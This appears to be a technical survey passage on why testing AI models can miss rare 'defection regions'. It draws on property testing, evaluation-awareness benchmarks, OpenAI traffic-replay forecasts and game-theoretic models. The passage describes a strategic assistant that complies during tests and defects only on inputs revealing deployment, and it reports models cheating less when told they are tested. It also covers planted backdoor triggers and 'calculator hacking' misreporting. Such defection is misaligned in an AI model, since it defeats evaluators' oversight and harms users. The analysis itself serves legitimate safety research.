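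Suppose ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.5, ℓ₀ = 0 and ℓ₁ = 0.8. The two possible risks are 0 and 0.4. After 1,000 tests, (1 − ε)ᵐ is still 0.905, and the bound on the expected error is 0.09. The best achievable error is twice that, because with about 90% probability no test lands in S, and the tester can then do no better than guess 0.2, which is wrong by 0.2 for either model. The bound is half as large because Srivastava counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks. About 30,000 tests would lower the bound to 0.005. If δ were also 0.0001, the two risks would differ by only 0.00008, and confusing the models would hardly affect the estimate.

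The bound depends heavily on the tester having no deployment inputs. In the example, the probability that ten deployment inputs would all miss S is only about one in a thousand. The proof also covers only passive testers and still assumes that the two models give identical answers outside S.

The bound requires that the tester cannot rule out the unsafe model in advance. It does not need Srivastava's further assumption that the two models' answers on S never overlap, because overlap would only make the tester's task harder. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorem constructs a worst case and does not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

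### How well models tell tests from real use

How much this matters in practice depends on how different tests are from real use. Researchers usually measure this by giving a language model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. It reports the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript, which is 0.5 for guessing. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. *EvalDetectBench* builds on a 2025 benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, on which Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

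If the AUROC is A, some cut-off on the model's ratings achieves a gap of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)). The gap is therefore at least 0.31 for the lowest AUROC, 0.76, and at least 0.53 for the highest. These figures are minimum estimates of τ for these transcripts. They do not determine how large δ can be when ε is close to zero, because many different patterns of error can produce the same AUROC.

The collection is also an imperfect stand-in for deployment. Li and colleagues took their deployment transcripts mostly from public sources, which are unlikely to match any one company's traffic. Which model wrote a deployment transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings, so some of the measured separation may reflect authorship. Li and colleagues also treat direct questioning as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but they have not tested whether the model answers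 honestly, as this assumes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids this assumption by training a simple classifier on models' internal activations. In all six models tested, the classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

The separation is much sharper when researchers have real traffic to compare with. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. A model that misbehaved on exactly the transcripts this classifier labels as production would do so in about 95% of production conversations (δ ≈ 0.95) and at most 1.1% of tests (ε ≤ 0.011). About 270 tests would expose such a model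 with 95% probability if ε were 0.011. In the groups where the classifier recognised every test, ε could be far too small for 270 tests to be enough. However, the classifier read complete transcripts, while a model deciding whether to misbehave has to act before it has seen the rest of the conversation.

#### Recognition and behaviour

These measurements show that τ is large for ordinary evaluations, so the inequality δ − ε ≤ τ does little to limit δ. They are not evidence that S contains anything, because a model that recognised every test but behaved the same way everywhere, with ε and δ both zero, would get the same scores. To learn about S, researchers have to compare behaviour.

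Comparisons so far have given mixed results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents react to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable production situations, so the tests overstated the danger of this kind of failure. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing its purpose shifted their success rates substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. Misunderstanding a test's purpose may therefore explain more of this gap than recognising that it is a test.

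In a small experiment on Anthropic's models, the change was in the more worrying direction, with the newer model cheating less when told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a test environment that tempted it to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The post describes its findings as very tentative, and the comparison uses only one environment, chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work.

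Anthropic's audits suggest that recognising a test often affects a model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 that used interpretability tools. The audit found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour.

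All of these comparisons concern behaviour common enough to count in a modest number of runs. A defection region with ε = 10⁻⁶ would not show up in any of them, whether or not the model could recognise tests.

### A strategic model facing an evaluator

Srivastava's bound treats S as fixed. Kovařík and colleagues ask which S a misaligned model would choose if it behaved as though maximising a payoff. In their game, an evaluator runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and deploys it for 10,000 uses only if it defects on none of them. A misaligned assistant receives a payoff of 1 for each deployed use in which it defects, a smaller payoff u for each in which it complies, and nothing if the evaluator rejects it.

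If the assistant can always tell tests from deployment, its best strategy is to comply in every test and defect throughout deployment. Passing the tests is then no evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Kovařík and colleagues note that the tests can still show the minimum the assistant is able to do. For example, if it writes secure code in a test, incompetence cannot explain insecure code later.

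If the assistant can never tell them apart, it has to defect at a single rate p everywhere. It chooses p to maximise the chance of passing times the payoff per use:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ · [p + (1 − p)u].

With u = 0, the best p is 1/1,001. The evaluator then catches the assistant with a probability of about 63%, and an assistant that is not caught introduces about ten vulnerabilities in its 10,000 uses. An accidental defect would also do the most expected harm at this rate, so a strategic assistant that cannot recognise tests does no more expected harm than the worst accidental defect. If complying in deployment is worth even a thousandth as much as defecting, the best p is zero, because any defection would put the whole deployment at risk.

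Even rare recognition of deployment can let an assistant pass every test. Suppose that 1% of deployed inputs could never occur in a test and reveal to the assistant for certain that it is deployed. All other inputs, including every test, reveal nothing, and the assistant remembers nothing between inputs. With u = 0, the assistant does best to defect only on that 1%. It then passes every test, however many are run, because ε is exactly zero. In deployment it introduces about 100 vulnerabilities, ten times as many as an undetected assistant that could not recognise deployment at all. Yet its accuracy at telling tests from deployed uses, in an even mix of the two, would be only 50.5%.

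If test inputs often contain signs that they are tests, but deployment inputs rarely contain signs that they are real, an input with neither kind of sign probably comes from deployment. The assistant may do best to defect on such inputs. Some tests also lack these signs, so the evaluator can catch the assistant defecting, and running more tests makes this more likely.

Evaluators who want more realistic tests tend to remove whatever looks artificial. That would not help with the assistant that waits for the 1% of deployed inputs that reveal deployment, because the tests contain nothing that identifies them as tests. The evaluator would have to add tests that contain whatever is distinctive about those deployed inputs.

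Kovařík and colleagues present the game as an illustration and warn against trusting its results where its assumptions fail. For example, enough tests can make the harm as small as one likes in the case without recognition, but not if even a few deployed inputs can be told apart from tests with certainty.

### Building tests from real traffic

Developers can try to close the gap by drawing their tests from deployment. An imperfect match still helps, since Srivastava notes that using a substitute distribution within τ of the real one shifts the estimated risk by at most τL. Matching only part of the test set helps too. If one test in ten is drawn from deployment, ε is at least δ/10, and the tester needs at most about ten times as many tests as with a perfect match.

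Williams and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had a candidate model write the next answer, and graded that answer for known kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of bad answers to forecast the rate after release. On three measures of test recognition, the scores for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for production traffic, while the scores for traditional evaluations were far higher.

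When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test set, built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of 13. For GPT-5.4, however, replay did no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2.

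Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the production system. Changes in what users asked mattered less. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Matching the users' messages is not enough, because the input includes everything else the model receives, such as the results of its tool calls.

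For coding agents, they used a second language model to simulate the results of tool calls. A GPT-5.4-based judge then compared real and simulated continuations of the same task. When the simulator had access to the original codebase, past tool results and similar aids, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. This is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it does not prove that the distributions match, because a judge's performance gives only a lower bound on τ and a better judge might tell them apart. Kovařík and colleagues consider it an open question whether more capable AI will help more with creating realistic tests or with telling them from reality.

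#### What matching cannot cover

Replayed traffic represents past use, and use changes. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new tools and the seasons among the causes. For a typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. If the trigger is an event that has not happened yet, S has no mass in the recorded traffic.

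The average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when Williams and colleagues replayed older data from WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI suggests that people who volunteered their chats for WildChat may have left out more sensitive uses, and that AI use has since changed considerably. The main study used recent traffic but left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and all traffic from developers' own applications, so its replays would have missed misbehavior that occurred only in those settings.

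High-stakes situations are rare in any traffic sample. Once ε equals δ, the test counts for random sampling apply again, so a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Some situations have no traffic to sample. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks for which models are probably not yet used. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, no matter how realistic the environment is.

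Long test interactions are hard to match to deployment because small differences add up. If each of 200 steps has an independent 1% chance of including something that occurs only in deployment, about 87% of interactions will include it at least once. Williams and colleagues replay only a single answer at a time. In early experiments on chat, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement. But an agent can make hundreds of tool calls that depend on, and may change, files and services outside the conversation. Rebuilding those files and services for a test is often infeasible. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would make the test realistic, but the model could then cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

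## Distance between functions in property testing

The test mass ε and the deployment mass δ both measure how far a defective model is from acceptable behaviour, ε under the test distribution of inputs and δ under the deployment distribution. Theoretical computer scientists have studied such distances since the 1990s in a field called property testing. They try to find how few queries are needed to distinguish functions that have some property from functions that are far from having it.

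A property is a set of functions, such as all functions that ignore their last input bit. The distance between two functions is the share of inputs on which they disagree, and a function's distance from a property is its distance from the nearest function that has it. A property tester with parameter ε must meet two conditions:

- It accepts every function that has the property with probability at least 2/3.
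- It rejects every function at distance ε or more from the property, again with probability at least 2/3.

If a function lacks the property but is less than ε away from a function that has it, the tester may give either answer. Fischer (2024) notes in *A basic lower bound for property testing* that the success probability of 2/3 is arbitrary, and any constant above 1/2 would do.

This gap lets a tester use fewer queries. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (1998), in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*, studied graphs with N vertices, where a query reveals whether an edge joins two vertices. One of their testers checks whether the vertices can be coloured with k colours so that no edge joins two of the same colour. The number of queries it uses does not depend on N. They justify the gap with the example of a graph that represents an engineering design, where each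 change to an edge costs money. The tester may accept a flawed design, but only one that is cheap to fix.

### Why a rare defection region falls in the gap

Let the property be "answers every input acceptably". The smallest repair to a defective model changes only its answers on S, so the model's distance from the property is exactly the test mass of S. For the model with three bad inputs in a million, this distance is 0.000003. A tester with ε = 0.01 may accept that model every time and still meet both conditions.

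Sometimes a valid tester doesn't need to query the function. Goldreich and colleagues point out that adding fewer than N edges can connect any graph with N vertices, and that this is a tiny share of the roughly N² pairs of vertices. Every large graph is therefore close to a connected one, so a tester that always answers "connected" is correct by definition. Similarly, if a developer already knew that a model misbehaves on at most 0.1% of inputs, a tester with ε = 0.01 could approve it without any queries.

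The engineering justification does not apply to dangerous behaviour. Distance counts the inputs that need a different answer, regardless of how much harm the wrong answers do. The justification also depends on someone being able to make the repair, but a developer who knows that only three answers need changing still doesn't know which three. To detect a region that small, a tester has to set ε to 0.000003 or below.

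### The price of a small ε

If the tester knows the right answer to every input, it can draw random inputs and reject at the first disagreement. By the formula for random tests with η = 1/3, it needs about 1.1/ε queries to succeed with probability 2/3. Fischer proves that no tester can do much better, for this or any other property that some functions have and others are far from having. For a comparison with a known function V, the proof extends the earlier argument about matching transcripts to adaptive testers. Suppose the defective model differs from V only on S, the fraction ε of inputs that the tester is least likely to query when it receives V's answers. The chance that any of its q queries lands in S is then at most qε. Until one does, every answer matches V's, so even an adaptive tester chooses the same queries as it would for V. The probabilities of accepting V and the defective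 model therefore differ by at most qε. They have to differ by at least 1/3, so q is at least 1/(3ε).

For three bad inputs in a million, this gives a minimum of about 111,000 queries, compared with about 366,000 for simple random testing. The bound is for the worst-case position of S, like the bounds on searching for a single hidden input.

These numbers seem to conflict with the best-known results in the field, which show that the number of queries needed to test many properties does not depend on the input length n. *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2026) lists many such properties, including being a conjunction (a function that returns 1 only if several conditions all hold), a halfspace (one that returns 1 when a weighted sum of the input bits passes a threshold) or a k-junta (one that depends on at most k of the n bits). Monotonicity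 is an exception. A function is monotone if switching an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (2025) puts the number of queries needed close to the square root of n, which is still far smaller than the number of possible inputs, 2ⁿ.

These results hold ε fixed, so there is no conflict. For fixed ε, comparing a model with a known function also takes a number of queries independent of n. But if S contains three inputs regardless of n, ε is 3/2ⁿ, so 1/ε is about 350,000 for 20-bit inputs and about 370 billion for 40-bit inputs.

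For small ε, the structure of the property hardly affects the number of queries needed. Bshouty and Haddad (2026), in *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold*, give a tester for k-juntas that uses on the order of k2ᵏ + 1/ε queries. For k = 10, the first term is about 10,000, so when ε is well below 1/10,000, the 1/ε term accounts for nearly all the queries. Bshouty and Haddad obtain similar results, always with the 1/ε term, for many other classes of functions.

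### Distance under an unknown distribution

Counting every input equally rarely matches how people use a model, so Goldreich and colleagues also defined distance under an arbitrary distribution D, as the probability that two functions disagree on an input drawn from D. In distribution-free testing, the tester is not given D, but it can draw samples from D and query any input. *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) counts samples and queries together and takes the worst case over all distributions. *Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (2022) credits Halevy and Kushilevitz with the first distribution-free testers for non-trivial properties, in 2007.

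If D is the deployment distribution, a model's distance from acceptable behaviour is δ, so a region that ordinary tests would almost never hit counts in full. A tester who can recognise bad answers needs about 1.1/δ samples from D, which is the same formula as before. The cost rises for properties that the tester has to judge by comparing several answers with each other:

| Property | Queries under the uniform distribution | Queries under an unknown distribution |
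|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | about 1/ε | at least a power of n |
| Halfspace | a power of 1/ε | about n |
| Monotone function | about √n at fixed ε | at least exponential in n |
| k-junta | about k/ε | at most about k²/ε |

A hard case for juntas shows why extra queries are needed. Chen, Liu and colleagues let D consist of inputs scattered at random. One function depends only on k hidden bits, while the other gives each scattered input a value by coin toss, which its close neighbours share. To tell the functions apart, the tester needs two inputs that agree on the hidden bits but have different values. The hidden bits divide the inputs into 2ᵏ groups, so random samples seldom fall into the same group, and inputs the tester constructs near a sample have the same value as that sample. A tester that must choose all its constructed inputs before seeing the function's value on any of them needs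 at least about 2^(k/3) queries. The figure in the table is for testers that can choose inputs based on earlier results.

*Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) studies a stricter model, in which the tester can query only inputs it has drawn from D. The model is meant for applications such as medical diagnosis, where researchers can examine a patient but cannot ask whether the same patient would be ill at a different height. Such a tester must accept any function at distance zero from the property under D, even if the function lacks the property elsewhere. If an AI model is tested only on recorded traffic, a defection region that the traffic does not include therefore does not count as a fault.

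### Reading weights instead of outputs

Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, apply property testing to small neural networks. Their tester reads one of the network's weights with each query and never submits an input to the network, so it is not a black-box tester.

In the simplest case, the network takes n bits, passes them through one hidden layer and returns 0 or 1. The property being tested is that it returns 0 on every input. If 1 stands for misbehaviour, this property is the reference hypothesis. Deciding exactly whether a network has the property is NP-hard even for someone who knows all the weights, so no efficient general method is known. A network is far from the property if changing a share α of the weights in each layer cannot reduce its rate of misbehaviour on uniformly random inputs to a small share γ.

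The tester reads the weights between randomly sampled input and hidden nodes, and checks whether this small subnetwork returns a clearly positive value on any input. This works because a network that is far from the property must give a strongly positive output on at least one input, and a random subnetwork approximately preserves that output. The number of weights the tester reads depends on α and the desired confidence, but not on the size of the network. The method is not yet practical, because with α = 0.1 and 90% confidence, the sample sizes in the proof come to about 2 × 10²² weights, far more than any existing network has.

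The result still shows that weights can reveal what random inputs miss. One of Czumaj and Sohler's networks returns 1 only if the number of ones in a first group of input bits is more than twice the number in a second group, which is twice as large. In a version with 1,000 input bits and groups of 300 and 600, a random input triggers it with probability below 10⁻¹⁶. As such networks grow, the number of random inputs needed rises exponentially, while the number of weights their tester needs stays constant. (Someone who knew the design could trigger the network with one input, by setting the first group to ones and the second to zeros.)

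However, a tester that measures distance in weights may accept a network with a backdoor. If changing a small share of the weights would remove the backdoor, the network counts as close to having the property.

Czumaj and Sohler also consider a distribution-free version, in which misbehaviour is weighted by its probability under an unknown distribution D. The tester may query individual weights and bits of inputs drawn from D. They prove that for every constant k above 1, any tester needs at least on the order of n^(1−1/k) queries, where n is the input length, so the number of queries must grow almost in proportion to n.

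For k = 2, the proof divides the input bits into secret pairs, and D produces only inputs in which exactly one pair is switched on. Half of the hidden nodes push the output towards 1, and the other half push it towards 0. In the defective network, both bits of a pair have the same random weight, +1 or −1, into each node that pushes towards 1. Their sum is 2 half the time and −2 otherwise, and the network replaces negative sums with zero, so the node contributes 1 on average. In the harmless network, the two weights are independent, and the average is 0.5. The nodes that push towards 0 contribute about 0.56 in both networks. The defective network therefore returns 1 on inputs from D, and the harmless one returns 0.

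A tester that reads weights cannot detect a difference until it has read both bits of some pair, which takes on the order of √n queries. The samples are little help, because each has only two ones among its n bits and every bit the tester reads counts as a query. A black-box tester could submit a whole sampled input to the network and would almost certainly see the misbehaviour on its first query. The theorem therefore limits testers that try to avoid reading whole inputs, and implies little about the number of black-box queries.

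### Distance relative to the defection region

Another way to keep a rare region out of the gap is to measure distance relative to the region's size. *Relative-error monotonicity testing* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for functions that return 1 on very few inputs. Let f return 1 on defection inputs and 0 on all others, and let g be a proposed description of the defection region. The relative distance from f to g is the number of inputs on which they disagree, divided by the number of defection inputs. Suppose 1,000 of a billion possible inputs are defection inputs, and g returns 1 on 900 of them and on 50 harmless inputs. Then f and g disagree on 150 inputs, so the ordinary distance is 0.00000015 and the relative distance is 0.15.

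The tester can still query any input. It can also request random members of S, each equally likely, because it might otherwise never find an input where f returns 1. In AI testing, these members would correspond to known incidents. A developer who has collected some could test whether they are all explained by a simple conjunction, such as "the request is in French, mentions a bank and includes an attachment". Chen, De and colleagues (2026) report in *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error* that testing for conjunctions takes on the order of 1/ε samples and queries, where ε is now the relative distance. This number no longer depends on how rare S is. For up to s alternative triggers of this kind, Chen, Pires and colleagues show that the number is at most a fixed power of s/ε, and they name fault detection as one application.

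Some kinds of trigger remain harder. If the model misbehaves whenever a weighted score passes a threshold, S is a halfspace, and the number of samples and queries must grow at least roughly with the logarithm of n. *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2026) gives a tester for inputs that follow a normal distribution. The number of samples and queries it needs grows with the thirteenth power of the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of S. At p = 10⁻⁹ this factor alone is far more than the roughly one billion queries that random search needs, so the tester is more efficient only for much rarer regions.

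Incidents also cannot replace queries. *Relative-error monotonicity testing* compares a function that returns 1 everywhere with one that returns 1 on a random half of all inputs. In both cases, samples drawn from the inputs on which the function returns 1 look like random inputs, so one cannot tell from a collection of incidents how many similar inputs are harmless.

It also does not easily show how many more defection inputs exist. Random members of S look the same whether S has a million members or half a million, until some of them repeat, which takes on the order of a thousand samples. Real incidents are even less informative, because users report only what they notice, and some parts of S may cause harm that nobody sees.

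This model of testing does not help before the first incident. If S is empty, computing the relative distance requires dividing by zero. Chen, De and colleagues assume that a request for a member of S then returns a special symbol, so the tester knows immediately that S is empty. A developer with no incident reports gets no such symbol and cannot tell whether S is empty or its members have not come up yet. Testing an unreleased model for hidden defection is a reasonable problem with no access to positive examples, though Chen, De and colleagues find it hard to imagine one. In that case the tester again needs about 1/ε queries, where ε is the test mass.

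### Correcting a function with known structure

Knowing enough about the reference hypothesis can make a rare defection region harmless even if nobody finds it. The classic example is self-correction of linear functions, which Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld described in 1993. The inputs are n-bit strings, added bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0. A function ℓ that returns 0 or 1 is linear if ℓ(x + y) = ℓ(x) + ℓ(y) for all x and y. Each linear function adds up a fixed subset of the input bits.

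Suppose f agrees with a linear function ℓ on all but a share ε of the inputs. To find ℓ(x), choose a random string r, query f on x + r and on r, and compute

f(x + r) − f(r).

If both answers are correct, this equals ℓ(x + r) − ℓ(r), which is ℓ(x). The string r is uniformly random, and so is x + r, because adding a fixed x only rearranges the strings. Each query is therefore in S with probability ε. The two queries depend on each other, but the probability that at least one is in S is at most 2ε. The result is therefore correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε for every x, including any x in S.

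For example, let ℓ add the first and third bits of a four-bit string, and let x be 1000. The correct value is 1, but f returns 0 because x is a defection input. If r is 0110, then x + r is 1110. If f is correct on these two strings, it returns 0 on 1110 and 1 on 0110. Subtracting the second value from the first gives −1, which equals 1 modulo 2, the correct value for x.

Repeating the trial and taking the majority answer makes the method very reliable. With ε = 0.05, a single trial is wrong at most 10% of the time, the majority of five trials at most 0.9%, and the majority of eleven, which takes 22 queries, at most 0.03%. Errors are even less likely when defection inputs are rarer. If only three of the 2²⁰ possible 20-bit strings are defection inputs, one trial fails with probability below six in a million, and the majority of three fails about once in ten billion.

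The guarantee doesn't depend on where x comes from, because the queries are uniformly random whatever x is. The corrected answers would be just as reliable even if every deployed input lay in S, so that δ was 1.

A tester can use self-correction to check whether a particular x is a defection input, but it must first come across one. It compares f(x) with the corrected value, so it doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. Chen, Liu and colleagues cite a theorem of Halevy and Kushilevitz that uses this advantage. If a property has a self-corrector and a tester for the uniform distribution that never rejects a function with the property, it also has a distribution-free tester. For linear functions, the tester can first check that f is close to some linear function, then draw inputs from D and compare f's answers with the corrected ones. If f disagrees with that linear function with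 probability δ under D, this takes about 1/δ samples, with a few queries for each.

The method has limits even for linear functions. Two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so f can be closer than 1/4 to at most one of them. If ε is 1/4 or more, the bound no longer guarantees that the majority is right. If f is close to the wrong linear function, self-correction returns that function's values. The guarantee also assumes that f answers each query independently. A model that stored earlier queries could compute x from r and x + r and change its answers accordingly.

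A language model asked to do linear arithmetic could be corrected in this way. To check its answer to "multiply x by 37 and give the remainder after dividing by 1,009", a user can ask the same question about x + r and about r, and subtract. No identity of this kind is known for general requests. The related queries would have to look random whatever the original request was, so that they are seldom in S, and their answers would have to determine the right answer to that request. Paraphrases of a request for medical advice may preserve the trigger along with the meaning. Unrelated requests would probably avoid the trigger, but a user couldn't work out the right medical advice from the answers.

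Most requests also have many acceptable answers, so there is no single correct value to recover. Random strings would not help, because they are mostly gibberish. Balcan and colleagues describe a similar problem in early experiments on recognising handwritten digits, where an algorithm invented its own images to be labelled. Realistic images are a tiny part of all possible images, and the results were poor. Comparing answers to paraphrases can still expose a trigger that depends on exact wording, but no bound like 1 − 2ε applies, because nobody knows how often a paraphrase of a defection input is itself a defection input.

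## Choosing queries by earlier answers

An adaptive tester can use earlier answers to choose its next query instead of sampling inputs at random. It can vary inputs that produced odd answers and avoid repeating queries. The argument against testing assumes that each query is in S, the set of defection inputs, with probability at most ε. For an adaptive tester this assumption needs a proof, and the proof works only if the answers to inputs outside S give no information about which inputs are in S.

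### Inputs hidden at random

Suppose that s of the K possible inputs are defection inputs, and that the set S of defection inputs is equally likely to be any set of s inputs. On all other inputs, the model gives the same answers as the reference hypothesis.

A tester that makes no random choices can list its m queries in advance because, as in Fischer's proof, every answer before the first hit matches the reference hypothesis. Each input on the list lies in S with probability s/K, so the chance that at least one lies in S is at most ms/K. If all inputs are equally likely in testing, s/K is the test mass ε, and the limit is mε, the same as for random tests.

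If exactly one of K possible inputs triggers defection, a tester that makes m different queries has an m/K chance of finding it. With a million inputs, the tester has a 0.1% chance of success after 1,000 queries and needs 990,000 queries for a 99% chance. A passive tester, whose random draws can repeat, needs about 4.6 million queries for the same 99% chance. Choosing the queries helps only by avoiding repeats, which hardly matters until the tester has covered a large part of the input space.

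### Yao's principle

Random choices can also help a tester. A tester that always queries the inputs in numerical order reaches a defection input at the end of the list last. Shuffling the list first gives it the same m/K chance of finding the input wherever it is.

Yao's principle, which Andrew Yao published in 1977, shows that no randomised tester can succeed with probability above ms/K for every possible S. A randomised tester could toss all its coins before the first query and then follow the fixed procedure that the coins select. When S is hidden at random, every fixed procedure succeeds with probability at most ms/K, so a random choice among such procedures does too. This probability is an average over all possible positions of S, so for at least one position the tester succeeds with probability at most ms/K.

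The random hiding is therefore only a device in the proof. One random instance that is hard for every fixed procedure is enough to bound all randomised testers in the worst case. *Learning Multiple Secrets in Mastermind* (2024) uses the principle this way to bound randomised algorithms that can react to earlier answers only a limited number of times.

For hidden inputs the bound cannot be improved much, because searching in shuffled order takes the same average number of queries for every S of a given size. Among a million inputs, it finds a single defection input after about 500,000 queries on average, and the first of three after about 250,000. This holds only if S does not depend on the shuffle. If a developer trains a model against a published list of tests, S may contain none of the listed inputs, in which case rerunning those tests will never find a defection.

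### Passwords and simple programs

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proved a version of the limit for a learner that must never be wrong. The learner has to identify an unknown set that contains a single binary string of length n, using membership queries that each ask whether a particular string is in the set. In the proof, an adversary who has not yet settled on the string answers "no" to every query, so each query rules out at most one string. The learner cannot be certain until only one string remains, so it needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case.

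*How Many Queries Are Needed to Learn One Bit of Information?* points out that adversary arguments like this do not readily apply to randomised learners, which might get lucky. Yao's principle can be used for those learners instead. After m misses, a learner can still guess one of the remaining strings, which raises its total chance of success to (m + 1)/2ⁿ. With 20-bit strings, a learner allowed a 10% chance of failure still needs 943,718 queries, compared with 1,048,575 for certainty.

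More elaborate questions often do not help. Angluin also lets the learner propose a single string and ask whether it makes up the whole unknown set, but the worst case is still 2ⁿ − 1 queries. Another type of question ends the search immediately. The learner asks whether a proposed set contains the whole unknown set and, if not, receives a missing member, which is the hidden string. An incident report from deployment similarly gives the tester a defection input without any search.

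A simple trigger mechanism can be just as hard to find as a complicated one. A finite automaton is a basic program that reads a string one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a few states it is in. Angluin notes that an automaton with n + 2 states can be built to accept only one string, of length n. With 42 states, it can accept only a single 40-bit password, which can take about 1.1 trillion queries to find. Knowing the automaton's exact size does not reduce this number.

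Knowing some of a model's faults may not help a tester find the others either. In another of Angluin's constructions, an input can have any of 2n features, arranged in n pairs. Applied to defects, the construction gives a family of models that all misbehave when both features of any pair are present. Each model also misbehaves on one further combination, which takes exactly one feature from each pair. With 20 pairs there are 2²⁰ such combinations, and a tester who fully understands the shared fault still needs 1,048,575 queries in the worst case to identify the other one. This is true even though adding features to a bad input never makes it acceptable, which might seem to make the search easier.

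Angluin contrasts this with learning from random labelled examples, where the learner only has to be approximately right. For single strings of length n, the number of examples then grows only in proportion to n. Fewer examples are enough because, as in property testing, the learner may name the wrong string and still count as successful if the hidden string is rare among the examples.

### How much risk can stay hidden

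Srivastava asks how badly an adaptive tester can misjudge a model's deployment risk. The proof hides a set of inputs, S, using a hash function, a formula that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1 in a way that looks random. S contains the inputs whose numbers are below ε.

The formula is a polynomial with m random coefficients, computed in a finite number system. Its values at any m different inputs are independent. A straight line, for example, has two coefficients. If its slope and intercept are random, its height at one point gives no information about its height at another, although the two heights together determine the line. Because of this independence, the next new input still has probability ε of lying in S whatever the earlier answers were, and m adaptive queries hit S with probability at most mε.

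This construction gives the same limit as hiding S completely at random, but without the enormous table a model would need to store an arbitrary set of inputs. To withstand 1,000 adaptive queries, the model needs only 1,000 coefficients and a way to evaluate the polynomial.

The rest of the proof uses the two-point method again, with a safe model and an unsafe one whose S is random. The safe model has risk ℓ₀, and the unsafe one has risk ℓ₀ + εL on average, where L is again the loss gap. From these Srivastava derives a worst-case expected error of at least

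(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With ε = 0.0001, L = 0.8 and 1,000 queries, this bound is 0.000018. Srivastava's bound for passive testers gave 0.09 for the same values and a deployment mass of 0.5, about 5,000 times larger. The difference comes from how much of the deployment S covers, not from adaptive testers being 5,000 times better at estimating risk. If the deployment distribution is fixed before S is drawn, each deployed input has probability ε of lying in S, so the average deployment mass of S is also ε, no higher than its share of test inputs. A tester who ran no tests and always guessed ℓ₀ would be off by only 0.00008 on average when the model was unsafe.

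The theorem also needs a condition that Srivastava does not state. The proof averages the deployment mass over all possible regions, including those that a clean record has ruled out. This is a good approximation only if most deployed inputs differ from the tested ones. If every user submitted the same input and the tester had already tried it, the tester would know the risk exactly.

### Deployment inputs chosen with knowledge of S

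The risk is much larger if whoever chooses the deployment inputs knows where S is. Suppose an attacker plants a single trigger, picked at random from K possible inputs, and later includes it in every request. The deployment mass δ is then 1. The tester does not know the trigger, so m queries still find it with probability at most m/K.

The two possible risks now differ by the full loss gap L. Srivastava's method then gives an expected error of at least

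(L/4)(1 − m/K).

With a million possible inputs, 1,000 queries and L = 0.8, this is about 0.2, a million times larger than if the deployment inputs had been chosen without knowledge of S. Even half a million queries only reduce it to 0.1. The tester needs close to K queries to be likely to find the trigger.

This bound holds no matter how much computation the tester uses. Srivastava describes a large gap between ε and δ as a computational phenomenon and proves it with cryptographic triggers. The counting argument shows that cryptography is not necessary for such a gap if the person choosing the deployment inputs has information about S and the tester has none.

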